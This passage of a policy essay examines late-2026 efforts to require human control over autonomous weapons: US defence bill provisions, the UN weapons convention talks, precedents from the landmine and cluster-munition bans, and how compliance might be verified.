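On 4 June 2026, US Senator Mark Kelly proposed *S. 4682*, a bill with rules on human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons. Four days later, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of both bills into its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy. The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9, with Kelly voting against it because of its cost and the war in Iran.

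The draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds to it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons would have to:

- let human operators supervise them, and intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give operators adequate monitoring data;
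- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The committee would also write the directive's review process into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would assign much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. The draft would also address Anthropic's other concern by banning the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

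These rules would not require a person to approve each attack. But the duty to let operators intervene goes further than the directive, which allows weapons without that option if they pass review. Under a strict reading, the duty would ban a drone that picks its own target after a jammer has cut its link to the operator, as Anthropic's clause does. Under a looser reading, a timer that makes the drone land might count as a way to end the attack.

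The duty may also be temporary. Senator Coons's office explains in its *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) that his bill requires a manual override only until an AI system is about as reliable as a system with a human crew. That is close to Amodei's position, which also depends on reliability. Deciding when a system has reached that threshold is difficult, because it could match a crew in tests and still fail in untested conditions. The rule would also give no lasting protection to people who want human control for reasons of dignity or responsibility.

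Supporters of a statute argue that the executive can change its own directives too easily. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University, told Small Wars Journal (*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026) that the Department's directives can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without Congress. He also warned that the Senate provision might preserve only the appearance of human control.

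Legislators also have to decide which version of the directive to make permanent. Kelly's provision is based on the 2023 text, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* recommends that Congress write the revised rules into law once they exist. If Hegseth loosens the directive, Kelly's provision would override his changes, whereas the Council's recommendation would make them law.

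The House of Representatives passed its own NDAA on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft called for updated policies on autonomous weapons without strengthening human oversight. The Senate had not started its debate, because Democrats blocked it on 14 July over the Iran war and the bill's cost.

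The stricter rules on human control therefore seem to exist only in the Senate committee's draft, and negotiators could drop them. Congress was still negotiating the final bill on 28 November, according to Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*

| US measure | Effect on human control or supplier limits | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; review of most autonomous weapons | 2023 text is the latest known version; update overdue |
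| January memorandum | "Any lawful use" term in contracts | In force |
| NSPM-11 | No supplier may be able to block use | In force |
| Senate draft NDAA | Operators must be able to supervise and intervene | Approved in committee only |
| House NDAA | Policy updates and incident reports | Passed by the House |

The November elections made a statute more likely. Democrats won both chambers, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If this year's negotiators drop the Senate provisions, he can put them into next year's draft. But Trump could veto that bill, and an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. By 12 November Democrats and their allies had won at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats, so they would need many Republican votes, or a bill that Trump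 wanted for other reasons.

### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Any of its 128 member states can block a decision.

An expert group had agreed on elements of possible rules before the review conference in Geneva on 16–20 November, but not on whether the rules should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that they wanted to ban some kinds of autonomous weapon, restrict others, and keep people responsible for the use of force.

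The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects. It would limit what other autonomous weapons can attack, where and for how long, and require them to have an effective off switch.

The ICRC's version would ban autonomous attacks on people, not on missiles, so it would suit missile defence much better than a general ban on autonomous attack. This would meet most of Emil Michael's objection about the Golden Dome. The ICRC's version is stricter than Anthropic's clause in another respect, because it would ban a weapon that selects and attacks people even if an operator could in theory stop it.

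Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that about 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, arguing that the existing laws of war are enough. LB.ua reports that Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, although its army probably has more to lose from a ban than most. This suggests that heavy use of drones does not by itself make a government oppose limits.

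China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it told CCW members that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In a 2022 paper it described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such weapons, so China could accept a ban on them and still keep almost everything the PLA is trying to build.

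Russia obstructed the November meeting from the start. It objected to the agenda and wanted to confine the European Union and other observers to a single session at the end of the week. Some formal meetings were cancelled because of these disputes.

The delegates agreed early on Saturday, as a compromise, to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, after which the experts will recommend whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. Campaigners called the result a "watered-down mandate", according to an Associated Press story published by WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

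The compromise changes nothing for developers until at least 2028, and a treaty would bind only the countries that joined. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW without Russian or American consent, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that 163 states backed a call for negotiations in the UN General Assembly in October, and that some observers and former military officials want countries to prepare for talks outside the CCW.

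### What happened with landmines

Campaigners against landmines pressured suppliers as well as governments. In *Exposing the Source* (1997), Human Rights Watch identified 47 US companies that had helped make anti-personnel mines, including many that made only components. It asked them to renounce the work, and 17 agreed, including Motorola. Those that refused included General Electric and Alliant Techsystems, a major mine producer.

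Thirty companies held out, so the pledges could hardly have stopped the Pentagon from buying mines. Mines were a tiny part of the business for an electronics company like Motorola, so it gave up little by promising to avoid them. A company that depended on mine contracts had much more to lose, and an AI start-up that sells only to armed forces would be in a similar position today.

The United States has not made anti-personnel mines since 1997, but the companies' pledges probably explain little of this, because the government had millions of mines in stock and Congress had banned exports in 1992. Even so, the campaign made mine production embarrassing for companies with consumer brands.

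Governments had a much greater effect. Canada led negotiations outside the CCW, and countries began signing the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997. More than 160 eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The legal export market still almost disappeared, because most potential customers had promised not to use mines. A treaty can therefore reduce what a supplier gains by ignoring it, even if the supplier's own government never signs.

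### Textron and cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill people years later. More than 100 countries, but not the United States, have joined a 2008 treaty that bans them.

In August 2016 Textron, the last US manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced that it would stop making its Sensor Fuzed Weapon. The company cited falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales. In May of that year the Obama administration had held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia after reports of civilian casualties in Yemen. Norway's state pension fund had excluded Textron from its investments years earlier because of these weapons.

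Textron's decision suggests that rules can affect a supplier they do not formally bind, by deterring its foreign customers, its investors and its own government. It is weak evidence that a company will give up a profitable weapon on principle, because the market Textron left was shrinking.

The army still had cluster munitions after Textron's exit, and in 2023 the United States sent old cluster shells from its stocks to Ukraine. Armed forces with a copy of an AI model on their own systems could likewise keep using it after its developer left the market.

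### Why five European countries left the mine treaty

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, after giving notice in 2025. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Their governments argued that they could not give up a useful defensive weapon when their enemy had kept it.

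This is the arms-race argument against usage restrictions, and it persuaded democracies that had accepted the rule for years. Lithuania had also left the cluster-munition treaty in March 2025. Norway borders Russia too but stayed in the mine treaty.

The withdrawals also brought back competition between suppliers. Poland, Finland and Lithuania have announced plans to produce mines again, so a company that still refuses to make them could now lose contracts that did not exist in 2024. A developer that supports a treaty on autonomous weapons faces the same risk, because countries could leave the treaty when they feel threatened.

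Blinding lasers are a more encouraging precedent. In 1995 the CCW banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness before any army had widely deployed them, and the United States, Russia and China all later accepted the ban. But armies had little need for these lasers, whereas autonomous attack was becoming more useful in Ukraine while delegates met in Geneva, so major powers have a stronger reason to reject limits on it.

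### Why software is harder to ban than a mine

A mine has one purpose, and a company knows when it is making one. A language model that plans supply convoys can also help plan an attack, so banning the model would also remove its harmless uses. Lawmakers therefore have to ban particular uses, and the user is usually a soldier on a closed network.

AI developers are more like the component makers of 1997 than the mine makers, because AI models, like chips, can have military or civilian uses. The same chip could go into a mine or a radio. Component makers could ask customers what the parts were for, but they couldn't track where every chip went. AI developers that sell through contractors or publish their models' weights have much the same problem.

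A Russian strike shows how hard it is to establish afterwards what a weapon did. On 6 July 2026 a drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cites a New York Times report that operators directed the drone to the station and AI then selected a specific target. In the wreckage, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small general-purpose computer, and software that seemed to recognise targets visually. They believed the software had aimed at propane tanks.

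The wreckage is good evidence of what the drone could do, but weaker evidence that nobody confirmed the final target, because the computer would hold no trace of an operator's command if the software did not record it. A software update could also allow a drone that previously required approval to attack without it. An inspector who counted drones, as one might count mines, would therefore learn little about which ones choose their own targets.

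### How governments could check

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armed forces would record the sensor data and the operator's commands for each attack. Software would calculate a cryptographic hash of the recording, a short code that changes if anyone alters the recording. The government would keep the recording secret but immediately give the code to an international body. If another country later alleged a violation, inspectors could ask for the recording and check that it matched the code.

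The method would make it hard to falsely claim afterwards that a human made the decision. But a government could refuse to release the recording, or never register the attack. The record would also show only that an officer pressed a button, not whether the officer understood the target, which was the reported problem in Gaza.

Imperfect checks can stop suppliers from undercutting one another. In the two-supplier example, dropping a limit brings a supplier an extra 5. Suppose the supplier also loses 2 in staff, users and principles. A supplier that secretly breaks a common rule then gains 3, whether or not its rival also breaks it. If the penalty for getting caught is 20, a 15 percent chance of detection is enough to cancel the gain. If the penalty is only 5, the chance has to be 60 percent.

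The US government could probably reach the lower figure with its own contractors. It can demand their records, and the Senate draft would require autonomous weapons to keep the most useful records. Policing the Department itself would be harder, since its officials would do most of the checking and much of the work is classified. Congress could assign some of the checking to auditors who do not report to Hegseth.

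Detection and punishment are much less certain between rival countries. Russia is unlikely to show foreign inspectors its targeting records, and other governments already impose heavy sanctions on it, which leaves them fewer ways to punish a violation. The Mine Ban Treaty has also relied mainly on countries' own reports and on outside monitors, but mines leave physical evidence that doctors and clearance teams can find. Under a treaty on autonomous weapons, most evidence of a violation would have to come from the government that committed it.
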